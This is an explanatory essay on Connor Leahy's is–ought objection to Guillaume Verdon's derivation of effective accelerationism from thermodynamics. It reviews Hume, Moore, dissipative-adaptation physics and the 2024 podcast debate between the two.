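# Can thermodynamics tell us what to want? Connor Leahy's is–ought critique of effective accelerationism

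## Who was debating, and what is the is–ought problem?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. It opposes people who want to slow or regulate AI, particularly those who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its members call these opponents "doomers" and "decels" (short for decelerationists). The physicist Guillaume Verdon, one of the movement's founders, derives its programme from thermodynamics, the physics of energy and entropy. In a debate in early 2024, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy objected that physics describes what happens, and that we can't derive what we should want from it. This objection is a form of the is–ought problem, which philosophers have argued about since the eighteenth century.

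Leahy built language models before he worked on AI safety. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, an open-source research group that set out to replicate GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose inner workings the company had kept private. In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety research company, and was its chief executive at the time of the debate. He announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was shutting down. He is now US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI and says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025.

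Verdon is a Canadian mathematical physicist who worked on quantum machine learning at Google. In May 2022, under the Twitter pseudonym "Beff Jezos", he and three other pseudonymous authors published the newsletter that launched e/acc. *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023. He is also the co-founder and chief executive of Extropic, which designs chips for thermodynamic computing. As Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* describes it, such a chip computes with the random jitter that heat causes in a circuit instead of suppressing it. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to expand this work and move it to the US. Five weeks later, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduced language-model designs for the company's Z1 chip, with more than a hundred times the energy efficiency of ordinary graphics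 processors.

The two met on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast about AI research, which released the recording on 3 February 2024. ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) runs close to three hours, and much of it concerns policy, including leaded petrol, open-source designs for fighter jets, the state of institutions, and whether governments should ban any technology at all. About 39 minutes in, the discussion turns to whether a civilisation should optimise for growth or for value. This leads into a chapter titled "Is vs ought", which starts at 52:38 and lasts just under ten minutes. A later chapter returns to morality for another 15 minutes.

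### Entropy and free energy

Entropy runs all through the debate, so some physics has to come first.

Physicists describe the air in a box by a few quantities, such as volume, pressure and temperature. An enormous number of arrangements of the molecules fit any one description, and entropy measures how many. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where S is the entropy, W is the number of arrangements, ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that sets the units.

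Suppose all the air starts in the left half of the box, behind a partition, and someone pulls the partition out. Each molecule wanders at random and is as likely to be on the left as on the right. With only 100 molecules, the chance of finding every one of them back on the left at a given moment is 1 in 2 to the power of 100, or about one in 10^30, and a real box holds vastly more than 100. So the air spreads out and stays spread out. This is the second law of thermodynamics in miniature: the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise. No molecule is aiming at anything. The spread-out arrangements simply outnumber the others by a ridiculous margin. (Entropy can fall in one place, as it does inside a refrigerator, provided that it rises by at least as much somewhere else, in this case the kitchen.)

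Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. For a system at a steady temperature and volume the formula is

F = U − TS

where F is the free energy, U is all the energy inside the system, T is the temperature counted from absolute zero and S is the entropy. The formula takes the total and subtracts a part, TS, which the disorder of the system puts out of reach.

A bicycle tyre shows the difference between F and U. Pump it up and let it cool to room temperature. Molecule for molecule, the air inside now has practically the same energy as the air in the room. Yet it can turn a small windmill on its way out of the valve, and the still air of the room can't. What sets the air in the tyre apart is its low entropy, since molecules in a tight space have fewer places to be. Put numbers on it: take about 25 litres of room air at 300 kelvin (27°C), squeeze it into half the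 space and let it expand again at the same temperature. Its entropy rises by about 5.8 joules per kelvin. U has not changed, so F drops by 300 times 5.8, or roughly 1,700 joules, and that is the most work the expansion can yield. (Part of it goes into pushing the room's air aside.)

Living things run on free energy too. They take it in as food or sunlight, use it to keep themselves in order, and give off heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings. This is standard physics, and e/acc's larger thesis starts from it. The physics is purely descriptive, so "tends to" expresses a probability here, though in everyday English it can suggest a leaning or a wish.

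### Hume's gap

The Scottish philosopher David Hume set out the is–ought problem in a single paragraph of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, at the end of the first section of Book 3, published in 1740. He wrote that every moral writer he had read starts with ordinary statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", then switches without notice to statements joined by "ought" and "ought not". Hume called the change imperceptible but "of the last consequence", meaning of the greatest importance. He argued that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer must explain how it could follow from statements that contain no "ought".

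The paragraph closes a longer argument that morality does not come from reason alone. In one of the argument's examples, an oak drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually outgrows the parent tree and kills it. Hume argued that the sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a child who murders a parent does to that parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked. He concluded that the wickedness cannot lie in the relation, and located it in the disapproval we feel when we think about the act. The example is weaker than Hume supposed, because a child, unlike a sapling, can understand what it is doing, but the point about "is" and "ought" does not depend on the example.

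A short argument shows the gap:

1. The entropy of the universe tends to rise.
2. Therefore, we ought to help it rise.

In logic an argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. This one is invalid. A householder who accepts the second law and still insulates the loft, which slows the flow of heat and with it the rise of entropy, has not contradicted anything. To make the argument valid we have to add a statement about value:

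1. The entropy of the universe tends to rise.
2. We ought to help along whatever the universe tends towards.
3. Therefore, we ought to help entropy rise.

The new second line is a bridge premise, a value statement that must be added to the facts before a conclusion about what we ought to do follows. With it, the argument is valid, and the only question left is whether anyone should believe the premise. Physicists can test the first line in a laboratory, but they have no comparable test for the second. The second line is also implausible when applied to other cases. For example, bodies tend to decay with age, but few people think we ought to speed up that decay.

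The conclusion could still be true, and facts matter a great deal to what we should do once we want something. If you want the dough to rise, you ought to keep it warm. The biology of yeast explains why warmth helps, and your desire for bread is the bridge premise. You may want the bread in order to feed your family, and want that for some further reason, but the chain has to end at a terminal value, something you want for its own sake, and the biology of yeast has no bearing on what that value should be.

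Scholars disagree about how much Hume meant to claim. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Hume on "Is" and "Ought"* (1959), read the paragraph as a complaint about writers who move carelessly from "is" to "ought". He thought Hume made the move himself, by way of human wants and needs. Most philosophers have taken from the paragraph the stronger claim that no statement about what ought to be follows solely from statements about what is. This stronger claim is the one that matters for an argument from thermodynamics.

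### Moore's naturalistic fallacy

The is–ought gap is different from the "naturalistic fallacy", a name that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore introduced in *Principia Ethica* (1903), though people often confuse the two. Hume was concerned with whether "ought" statements follow from "is" statements. Moore held that anyone who defines "good" as some natural property, such as pleasure or fitness, has confused goodness itself with a property that good things may well have.

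Moore's test for this is the open question. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can ask whether something that everyone agrees is pleasant is also good. If the definition were correct, the question would be silly, like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But a person who knows what both words mean can still wonder about the answer. Moore thought that the same would happen with any natural property put in place of pleasure, and concluded that "good" names something simple that no one can define.

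One of Moore's targets was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who tried to derive ethics from evolution. By Moore's account, Spencer went from "more evolved" to "better" without noticing that these are different ideas. An argument that went from "uses more energy" to "better" would be open to the same objection.

One objection can apply without the other, though. Someone who says, "I want civilisation to use as much energy as it can, and so should you," commits no naturalistic fallacy, because they have defined nothing. They have stated a value, which we can accept or reject. Someone who insists that "good" simply means "uses more energy" can answer Hume, since the definition links the fact to the value, but that definition is subject to Moore's test.

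### Is the gap real?

Not all philosophers accept the gap. In *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960), A. N. Prior, a logician from New Zealand, argued that logic alone can take us from non-moral premises to a moral claim. By the ordinary rules for "or", "Tea-drinking is common in England" implies that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If that mixed sentence counts as a moral claim, we have derived a moral claim from a fact. If it doesn't, we can add the factual premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and the two non-moral premises together imply that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

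Prior's examples do refute the is–ought gap in its simplest wording. Charles Pigden offered a repair in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989), arguing that an "ought" that appears in the conclusion but not in the premises is idle, because we could replace the moral phrase with any other of the same grammatical kind and the argument would stay valid. For example, Prior's tea-drinking argument remains valid as "Tea-drinking is common in England, so either it is common or all New Zealanders are made of glass." An "ought" like this can't give the guidance that a political programme needs.

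John Searle's *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) is a more serious challenge, because it reaches a conclusion that people act on. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." Searle infers that Jones has promised, so he has taken on an obligation, so he is under an obligation, and so, other things being equal, he ought to pay. Critics including R. M. Hare replied that the step from the promise to the obligation relies on an unstated value judgment, that we ought to keep to the rules of promising. Searle answered that the rule is part of what "promise" means. Even if he was right, the derivation depends on a human institution whose rules already create obligations, and the second law of thermodynamics is not such an institution.

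Ethical naturalists go further than either of them and hold that moral facts *are* natural facts. Many reject Moore's test because competent speakers can doubt whether two words name the same thing even when they do, as people once could with water and H2O. Richard Boyd, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), argued that we could discover what goodness is in a similar way. He proposed that it is a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and control over one's own life, and that tend to support one another. If a naturalist of this kind is right, then some facts about nature do settle what is good. But chemists had to establish that water is H2O against rival theories, and anyone who thinks that goodness is a thermodynamic quantity has to do the same against rivals that include Boyd's proposal.

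## What does e/acc say thermodynamics shows, and does the physics support it?

In July 2022, two months after the newsletter that launched the movement, Verdon and a co-author who posts as Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The bulleted list, which they say they wrote quickly, leads from the physics of matter to capitalism and then to a political programme.

### From matter to markets

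The list begins with dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England. He proposed that when an outside source, such as a lamp, keeps driving energy into matter, the matter tends under some conditions towards arrangements with a history of absorbing work from the source and dissipating it as heat. Verdon and Bayeslord concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They saw life as an example. An organism that copies itself leaves behind more things that consume free energy, so on their account thermodynamics favours replication, and evolution is a special case of the same principle.

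Verdon and Bayeslord turned next to intelligence. Evolution adapts a species over many generations, whereas an intelligent animal can adapt within its own lifetime by spotting patterns that lead it to resources. They then discussed firms and states, which they called "meta-organisms" because each consists of many people acting together. These compete for resources, and markets direct resources to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. For this reason they called capitalism a form of intelligence, and they noted that the philosopher Nick Land had emphasised this view before them.

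All of this is description, whether or not it is correct. The prescription begins in the next bullet, where they wrote that one goal of e/acc is to acknowledge this principle of adaptation "but also help its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it". The better-known line, that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", comes further down the list.

In the early bullets, life converts free energy into entropy, but by the "will of the universe" line, civilisations convert it into "utility". Utility is usefulness to somebody, which no physics instrument measures. A warehouse fire, for example, turns plenty of free energy into entropy but produces nothing that anyone wants.

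To support their politics, the *Notes* add Ronald Fisher's theorem from biology that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Verdon and Bayeslord inferred that a civilisation should maintain variety among its firms and technologies, and that heavy regulation slows progress by suppressing that variety. But fitness in Fisher's sense is success at leaving offspring, and the theorem applies equally to a flu virus. Verdon and Bayeslord also declared no "particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future that belonged to machines could count as a success. They added that we needn't worry about those machines being unconscious, because unconscious intelligence would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. It's hard to see how they derived this, since no equation in thermodynamics has a term for consciousness.

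### What the Crooks theorem compares

The "exponentially" in their claim goes back to an equation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, now called the Crooks fluctuation theorem:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(σ)

P(forward) is the probability of some process, and P(reverse) is the probability of its exact reversal, starting from where the process ended and with any outside driving run backwards. σ is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant, and exp(σ) means 2.718… raised to the power σ.

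A process and its reversal are equally likely when σ is 0, but when σ is 10, a minute amount of entropy, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. A one-kilogram book dropped ten centimetres onto a table releases about one joule as heat. At room temperature that makes σ roughly 2.4 × 10^20, so nobody ever sees the reverse, in which the table cools slightly and the book rises into the air.

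The theorem compares a process with its own reversal, not with a different process. Suppose either of two processes might happen to the same system in the next hour. Process A would produce 10 units of entropy and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Process B would produce 2 units and has a one-in-two chance. Crooks's equation implies that A is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, and B about 7 times as likely as its reversal. B is still half a million times as likely as A, even though it produces less entropy.

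Verdon made the stronger claim in an interview soon after *Forbes* revealed his identity. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely", and that the universe "wants to produce more entropy". He is right that people produce far more heat than rocks of the same mass. A resting person even produces about 7,000 times as much heat per kilogram as the Sun. But the heat output of people who already exist doesn't establish how likely matter is to arrange itself into people. He also says that according to the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically", but no quantity in the equations corresponds to "better".

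### England's fuller result

England and his colleagues Nikolay Perunov and Robert Marsland did derive an equation that compares rival outcomes, in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2016). Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, restates it as a product of three factors. For a system that starts in one state and might end up in either A or B after a set time, it amounts to this:

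P(A) / P(B) = exp(−(E_A − E_B)/kT) × (R_A / R_B) × (D_A / D_B)

The first factor compares the energies of the two outcomes, E_A and E_B, and favours the lower one (k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature). R is the probability of returning from an outcome to the start in the same time, with the driving reversed. It reflects how accessible the outcome is, since a state behind a high barrier is hard to enter and hard to leave. Only D concerns dissipation, and it grows with the work that the system dissipates on its way to the outcome.

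So, other things being equal, more dissipation makes an outcome more likely, but other factors can outweigh it. Say A and B have the same energy, and the dissipation factor favours A by 22,000 to 1. If a barrier makes A's R a million times smaller than B's, B is still about 45 times as likely as A.

The dissipation factor, D, is 1 divided by the average of exp(−W/kT), where W is the work dissipated along each possible path, so rare paths that dissipate very little have a large effect on it. Suppose 99% of the paths to an outcome dissipate 20 units of work (in units of kT) and 1% dissipate none. The average dissipation of 19.8 units would by itself suggest a D of about 400 million, but D is actually 100. Dissipation therefore has to be consistent across paths to raise D much. In anything as complicated as a cell, let alone an economy, nobody can calculate these averages or the return probabilities.

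England himself raised the problem of rare paths in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015). He also raised a more basic problem, that a system that has absorbed work in the past may not be able to keep absorbing it. A loud enough note can make a wine glass ring, but it can also shatter the glass, and the shards no longer resonate with the note. England concluded that we can't assume dissipation rates always increase over time. Close to equilibrium they can even decrease, because there his result reduces to an older one by Ilya Prigogine, in which a system settles into the state that produces the least entropy its constraints allow.

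The hypothesis still has some evidence. Ueltzhöffer points to simulations from 2017, including some of many chemicals reacting together, in which driven systems organised themselves into states that depended on their history of dissipation. He also gives probably the best scientific support for e/acc's step from life to intelligence. Any system that responds to a changing environment stores some information about it, but only part of that information helps predict what the environment will do next. Susanne Still and colleagues proved in 2012 that the useless part sets a minimum on the work the system wastes. A system that has to survive on little energy therefore has to be good at prediction.

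This is a pressure towards *less* waste, which seems to conflict with the overall tendency towards more. Ueltzhöffer reconciles the two by describing a hierarchy. The Sun burns hydrogen, plants live on the sunlight, and other organisms live on the plants. Each level has less free energy to draw on, so the structures near the top have to be very efficient. Thermodynamics still favours these structures over none, because they release energy that would otherwise stay locked up. If he is right, the arrival of intelligence fits the second law, but taking that as a reason to burn energy faster ignores the half of his argument about efficiency.

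### From a dish to the universe

England's equation applies to a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a steady temperature while something outside drives it. A dish of algae under a lamp qualifies, and the Earth under the Sun roughly does too. The universe as a whole doesn't, because as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside it to drive it. The ordinary second law still holds for the universe, but it doesn't favor life.

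Even for planets, dissipation predicts very little. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so the two receive about the same total sunlight. Mercury turns its share into heat without any life. On Earth, too, sunlight that misses a leaf still becomes heat by warming the soil.

A defender of e/acc could answer that life and technology reach stores of energy that would otherwise remain untapped. This is a fair point, and close to Ueltzhöffer's. Nuclear reactors split uranium that would otherwise have decayed over hundreds of millions of years and released much less energy. A civilisation with fusion power could also release energy from hydrogen that no star will ever burn.

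But making black holes would produce far more entropy than a civilisation would. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun, used all its light for ten billion years and released the energy as heat at the temperature of deep space would produce about 4 × 10^43 joules per kelvin of entropy. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 1.5 × 10^54 joules per kelvin, tens of billions of times as much. Anyone who wanted to maximise entropy would therefore turn stars into black holes instead of building a civilisation. The Sun will not become a black hole by itself, because the pressure of its matter holds it up. This is the accessibility factor again, since an outcome can have vastly more entropy than the alternatives and still not happen.

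The descriptive claim holds in a modest form. Living things run on free energy, driven matter can organise itself, and prediction can help a system run efficiently. Organisms that gather more resources often leave more descendants, though Darwin explained that without thermodynamics. Extending this to firms and markets is an analogy, perhaps a good one, but nobody has derived it from the work of Crooks or England. Neither man's equations support the claim that physics favours "greater and smarter civilizations" across the universe.

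### What should we maximise?

The quantity to be increased also varies from one statement of the theory to the next, which makes the theory harder to act on. In 2022 it was entropy in one bullet and utility in another. The main recent statement is Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (2026), an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers. There Verdon calls e/acc a framework built up from physics for describing "what is good, what is moral from first principles". He proposes free energy capture as a measure of progress, and also speaks of maximising persistence, which is how long a living or lifelike system maintains itself. For civilisations, he uses the Kardashev scale. Near the end of the interview, the "ultimate good" is the total intelligence of civilisation.

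The Kardashev scale is the easiest of these to pin down. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 that we rank civilisations by the power they use, and Carl Sagan later turned his ranks into a continuous scale:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is the power in watts, and log10 P is the exponent to which we must raise 10 to get P. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or 2 × 10^13, whose logarithm is 13.3, so K = 0.73. To reach K = 1, a Type I civilisation, we would need 10^16 watts, 500 times as much as now. In the interview, Hsu imagines alien visitors finding a civilisation that captures half the energy of its sun, which would put it slightly above K = 2. Verdon agrees that this is a fair picture of e/acc's goal.

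Some researchers hope to derive the climb up this scale from physics. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) proposes that systems favour whichever pathways use up free energy fastest, and that this principle "forces Kardashev ascent". If it were an established law, it would support e/acc's description much more than England's work does, but it is still a proposal, and it has to be reconciled with Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production.

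Verdon treats his various quantities as different views of one thing. He argues that systems have to capture free energy to persist, and have to get smarter to capture more of it. That is often true, but not always. Botanists have grown date palms from seeds that survived near the Dead Sea for about 2,000 years by using almost no energy. Verdon's own work on efficient chips also separates the quantities. He hopes for 10,000 times as much intelligence per watt. If we achieved that and then halved our use of power, civilisation's total intelligence, which he reckons as watts multiplied by intelligence per watt, could rise 5,000-fold while K, another of his measures of progress, fell by 0.03. A loose correlation between these quantities is enough for describing history, but an instruction to maximise has to specify which one.

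Verdon told Manifold that he wanted to set out the theory more carefully in peer-reviewed papers, and that he had teamed up with people from the lab of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. As of early December 2026, searches of preprint servers and news sites turn up no such paper. It would need to explain how the two theories relate, because they use "free energy" to mean different things. Friston's free energy is a statistical quantity, an upper limit on how surprising an organism's sensations are under its model of the world, and can't be used as fuel. His theory that organisms minimise it therefore doesn't contradict Verdon's advice to capture as much free energy as possible, but success by one measure doesn't automatically mean success by the other. Ueltzhöffer, who worked in Friston's group, gives the kind of argument that could connect prediction with energy, and his is based on efficiency.

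### A limit on heat

Other writers have started from much the same physics and arrived at different advice. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) begin with a position close to e/acc's. Their answer to whether the growth of AI should be halted is "an unequivocal no". They call growth and increasing complexity "innate, physical imperatives of the universe", and think an artificial halt would go against the nature of life.

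Almost all the energy a data centre uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Fossil and nuclear fuels add to the heat the Earth must lose, whereas solar and wind power redirect energy that was already arriving. Spread over the whole surface of the planet, the power we use today comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. The 10^16 watts that the Kardashev formula assigns to a Type I civilisation would come to about 20. If nuclear power supplied that energy on Earth, the extra heating would be several times the roughly 3 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases and other pollution now add.

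Zhu and Zhu sketch four paths. Without AI, economic growth pushes the planet's heat output past its limit. On the accelerationist path, AI makes the economy more efficient, and civilisation uses all the savings for more computing until it runs just below the limit. They reject this path as fragile, since one solar flare or unforeseen climate feedback could push the planet past the limit. The environmentalist path leaves most of the savings unused, which they think would make us too weak to deal with pandemics or asteroids. They prefer a middle path, on which intelligence keeps growing but total heat output never rises above its present baseline. Their curves are schematic and not based on measurements, and their "physical imperatives" go well beyond anything England derived.

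Even so, Zhu and Zhu accept nearly everything Verdon says about the direction of nature, and they still want a cap on energy use, which is how the Kardashev scale measures progress. The second law is equally compatible with Verdon's view of unused energy as an opportunity and their view of it as a safety margin.

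## What did Leahy argue in the debate?

Leahy's objection doesn't depend on any of the faults in Verdon's physics. He even remarked during the debate that the two of them see the workings of the world in much the same way. He disputed the step from that picture to a programme. Set out in full, the argument he was attacking looks like this:

1. Physics favours futures in which life and civilisation capture and use more free energy.
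2. Faster technological progress, above all in AI, brings those futures sooner.
3. We ought to want what physics favours, and the sooner the better.
4. Therefore, we ought to speed up technological progress.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims of fact. Step 3 is the bridge premise, which e/acc's founders mostly leave unstated. They come closest to stating it when they write of following the "will of the universe", where they assume both that the universe has a will and that we should go along with it. Leahy rejects step 3, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow, for Hume's reason. Even proof that the laws of physics favour large, energy-hungry civilisations everywhere would establish only step 1 and leave step 3 as doubtful as before.

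*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay mostly about England's equation, gives two arguments against step 3. The first is that nature also had a "penchant for infant death", and we felt no duty to respect it. (For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up.) The second is that if we can choose whether to follow nature's preference, it can't be very strong, since someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to fall.

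The second argument works only against a tendency that nothing can resist. England's result is about probabilities, which people can change, so a follower of e/acc can say that the future is likely and still needs our help. But a tendency that people can resist gives them no reason to help it along.

Verdon's own history suggests why step 3 might appeal to him. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he says that mathematicians and physicists can reason their way into nihilism when they learn that the universe may end in heat death, the state in which no free energy remains, and decide that "there's no point". Understanding the forces that produced life and intelligence pulled him out of this. The pessimistic inference has the same gap as the optimistic one. "Everything will end, so nothing matters" follows only if we add that nothing matters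 unless it lasts forever. We can reject that premise without any thermodynamics, because a holiday can be worth having even though it ends.

### Friendship and evolution

In the chapter on growth and value, Leahy argued that someone who cares only about growth must give up anything else that gets in its way. Verdon asked how Leahy's values could be anything other than growth. According to one viewer's notes, which paraphrase what the viewer called a chaotic conversation, Leahy answered that he likes puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he likes friendship, then answered his own question by saying that evolution hard-coded it into humans. Leahy replied that Verdon was mixing up "is" and "ought".

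The viewer thought this was unfair, complaining that Verdon had stated a fact about evolution and Leahy had used philosophical jargon to dismiss it. Other viewers replied that Verdon really had confused "is" with "ought", though one wished Leahy had explained how.

Verdon was very probably right that evolution explains why humans make friends, since people who could rely on allies were more likely to survive and raise children. But he was mistaken if he meant that friendship is therefore really a means to growth, and that Leahy should care about growth instead. This is the natural way to read his remark, because the two men were arguing about whether Leahy's values reduce to growth. Leahy was probably right, then, but he was objecting to a conclusion Verdon hadn't stated, so it's not surprising that some of the audience missed his point.

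Much of the trouble comes from the word "why", which people use to ask for either a cause or a reason. If someone asks why you believe that seven eights are 56, you could say that a teacher made you recite it, which explains the belief. You could also say that you get 56 when you count seven rows of eight coins, which justifies it. Being made to recite an answer would explain your belief in it even if the answer were wrong.

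Similarly, a value's evolutionary origin doesn't tell us whether we should hold it. We evolved a taste for sugar because calories used to be scarce, but it doesn't follow that we ought to eat as many calories as possible. We evolved sexual desire because sex leads to children, but a couple who use contraception aren't making a mistake. Evolution probably also contributed to our taste for revenge and our suspicion of strangers. If an evolutionary origin were enough to justify or discredit a value, it would justify or discredit these along with friendship, so we'd need some other standard to tell them apart.

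Learning where a value came from can still give us a reason to reconsider it. Someone who discovers that an advertising campaign made them want a watch may well stop wanting it. But they stop because they care about something else, such as their savings or making up their own mind. Without those other values, knowing where the desire came from wouldn't settle whether to keep it. Someone who hears the evolutionary explanation of friendship, thinks it over and still wants friends has not overlooked anything.

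The same reasoning applies to Leahy. "Leahy likes friendship" is a fact about Leahy, and it doesn't imply that anyone ought to promote friendship. His position differs from Verdon's only because he presented friendship as something he values and didn't claim to have derived that value from physics.

Verdon can be read more generously. *Sam Harris and the Is–Ought Gap* discusses a similar stalemate between the physicist Sean Carroll and the writer Sam Harris, who thinks science can tell us what is good. It traces the confusion to two ideas of what a moral argument is for. A logical argument aims to prove a statement, while a dialectical argument aims to persuade a particular person by rational means, so it can start from what that person already cares about. Perhaps Verdon was attempting a dialectical argument: you love friendship, friendship exists because it helped our ancestors flourish,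 so you should love what helps us flourish. This might persuade someone who values friendship for its usefulness, but it would not persuade someone who values friends for their own sake, as Leahy apparently does. Even if it succeeded, it would rely on the listener's values for the bridge premise.

Leahy discussed the same subject on the day of the debate, in footage that the podcast released in April 2024. The summary of MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024) describes his view of life as a process that "rides entropy". So Leahy seems willing to describe life in thermodynamic terms, as Verdon does. But a person can accept that description without wanting the outcome that thermodynamics tends toward.

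According to the summary, Leahy also separated the epistemological, decision-theoretic and aesthetic aspects of morality, and referred to "Hume's guillotine", another name for the is–ought gap. On the usual meanings of these words, the epistemological part concerns what is true and how we know it, the decision-theoretic part concerns which actions best serve our aims, given what we believe, and the aesthetic part concerns which aims we have in the first place. Physics can contribute a great deal to the first two. For example, we can use it to calculate how much energy a city needs and whether a given reactor will supply it. But physicists have no special authority on the third part, which includes whether a world with more cities is lovelier than one with more forest. The is–ought objection doesn't depend on the word "aesthetic", which may sound too light for a preference between happiness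 and torture, and which many philosophers would reject. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can also deny that thermodynamics contains them.

### The false vacuum

One test case in the debate comes from particle physics. Empty space may be a false vacuum, meaning that it is not in its lowest possible energy state. If one small region dropped to a lower state, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy all the matter it reached.

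Leahy first raised this about 29 minutes in, when the two were discussing whether society should ban any technology. He asked whether someone who found a way to trigger the collapse should publish it. Verdon asked in turn what we would do if there were dangerous aliens. His question raises the opposite risk, that a civilisation that holds back may be too weak to defend itself.

Leahy's question came from a general worry about technology. He said that AI was only the most pressing example, and that if he had been born 50 years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons. He compared a civilisation that accelerates without precautions to someone who keeps rolling a die on which one face means death. If the chance of a fatal accident were 1% per decade, a civilisation would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.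 This argument doesn't depend on the is–ought gap, because even someone who cares only about growth should want to avoid extinction, which would end growth.

Leahy raised the false vacuum again an hour later, when the conversation returned to morality, this time to challenge e/acc's goal. Verdon had said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, not entropy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum.

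The viewer who disliked the friendship exchange called this question bad faith, since Leahy must have known that nobody in e/acc wants to destroy the universe. Another viewer, who also thought Leahy had debated poorly, defended the question. When people say they value something, we normally assume that they value other things too and will make sensible exceptions. But Verdon had traced his goal to the Crooks theorem, and the exponent in that equation contains the entropy produced and no term for such exceptions. If Verdon gets his goal from the equation, it's fair to ask what happens when the entropy produced becomes enormous.

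I think the defence succeeds against the charge of bad faith.

 

Leahy's explanation on Twitter afterwards supports this reading. He said that he often asks conditional questions to find out where a disagreement lies. For example, he might ask whether someone would oppose open-sourcing a powerful AI *if* it were dangerous. If they say no, arguing with them about the danger is pointless. His question about the vacuum works the same way. A "no" from Verdon would have shown that he cares about something besides free energy, and they could then have discussed what that was. A "yes" was conceivable too, since the conversation also touched on Nick Land, who is known for welcoming a future without humans.

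As physics, the question is shakier. One person in the same discussion asked how anyone could harness the energy that a collapsing vacuum releases. Whether the collapse would serve Verdon's goal depends on what he meant by maximising free energy:

- If he meant having as much of it as possible, he should want to *prevent* the collapse, which would use up an enormous store.
- If he meant capturing it, the collapse is useless, because no person or machine would survive to do the capturing.
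- If he meant dissipating it as fast as possible, which one commenter thought was closest to his earlier writings, the collapse looks more attractive.

Even the last case is uncertain. The physicist Sidney Coleman calculated in 1977 that, in the simplest model, the energy released goes into speeding up the wall of the expanding bubble, and the space behind the wall is empty. The process is violent, but it doesn't obviously turn much energy into heat.

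Leahy could have chosen examples that avoid these problems. He could have used black holes to argue against the goal of producing entropy, since they hold far more of it than any civilisation could produce. To argue against the goal of capturing free energy, he could have imagined a swarm of solar collectors that surround the Sun, repair and copy themselves, and do nothing else. They would capture vastly more energy than humanity does, for billions of years, with nobody there to enjoy it. If Verdon would count that as a triumph, few people will want to join him, and if he wouldn't, he values something besides capturing energy.

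Verdon must then either accept whatever maximises the physical quantity or make exceptions. Sensible people make exceptions, and Verdon did concede at one point that growth was not his only terminal value. But he can't derive the exceptions from the equation. If he uses his other values to decide when to follow the universe and when to refuse, those values take over the role that step 3 was supposed to play.

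### Pushing a goal to its extreme

The same viewer complained more broadly that Leahy's method would make any goal look ridiculous. The method is to get an opponent to name something they want, imagine a world with as much of it as possible and nothing else, and express horror. Someone using it on Leahy could conclude that because he likes puppies, he wants everyone to cuddle them until the crops fail. They could also conclude that he favours human extinction, because it would stop the development of dangerous AI, as he wants.

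The extinction example is easier to answer, because Leahy wants to stop AI development to keep people alive, and killing them would defeat that purpose. A goal that serves a further goal is limited by it. But e/acc's founders often present growth as a terminal value, the measure of what is good, so no further goal determines how much growth is enough.

The puppy example is harder to answer, because Leahy does seem to value puppies for their own sake. But he named them as one item in a list, and the parody drops the rest, including the happiness of the people who would starve. Someone with several values can trade them off, and would stop cuddling puppies to bring in the harvest. The parody does work against a person who values only puppies, and Verdon's position is similar when he calls growth the good. Leahy's extreme cases don't apply when Verdon treats growth as a useful guide alongside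 other things, but he has then given up the claim that physics shows what is good.

Leahy's defenders also appealed to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the 1970s he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. For example, a school's exam results may reflect how much its pupils have learned until the school's funding depends on them and teachers spend the spring term drilling pupils on past papers.

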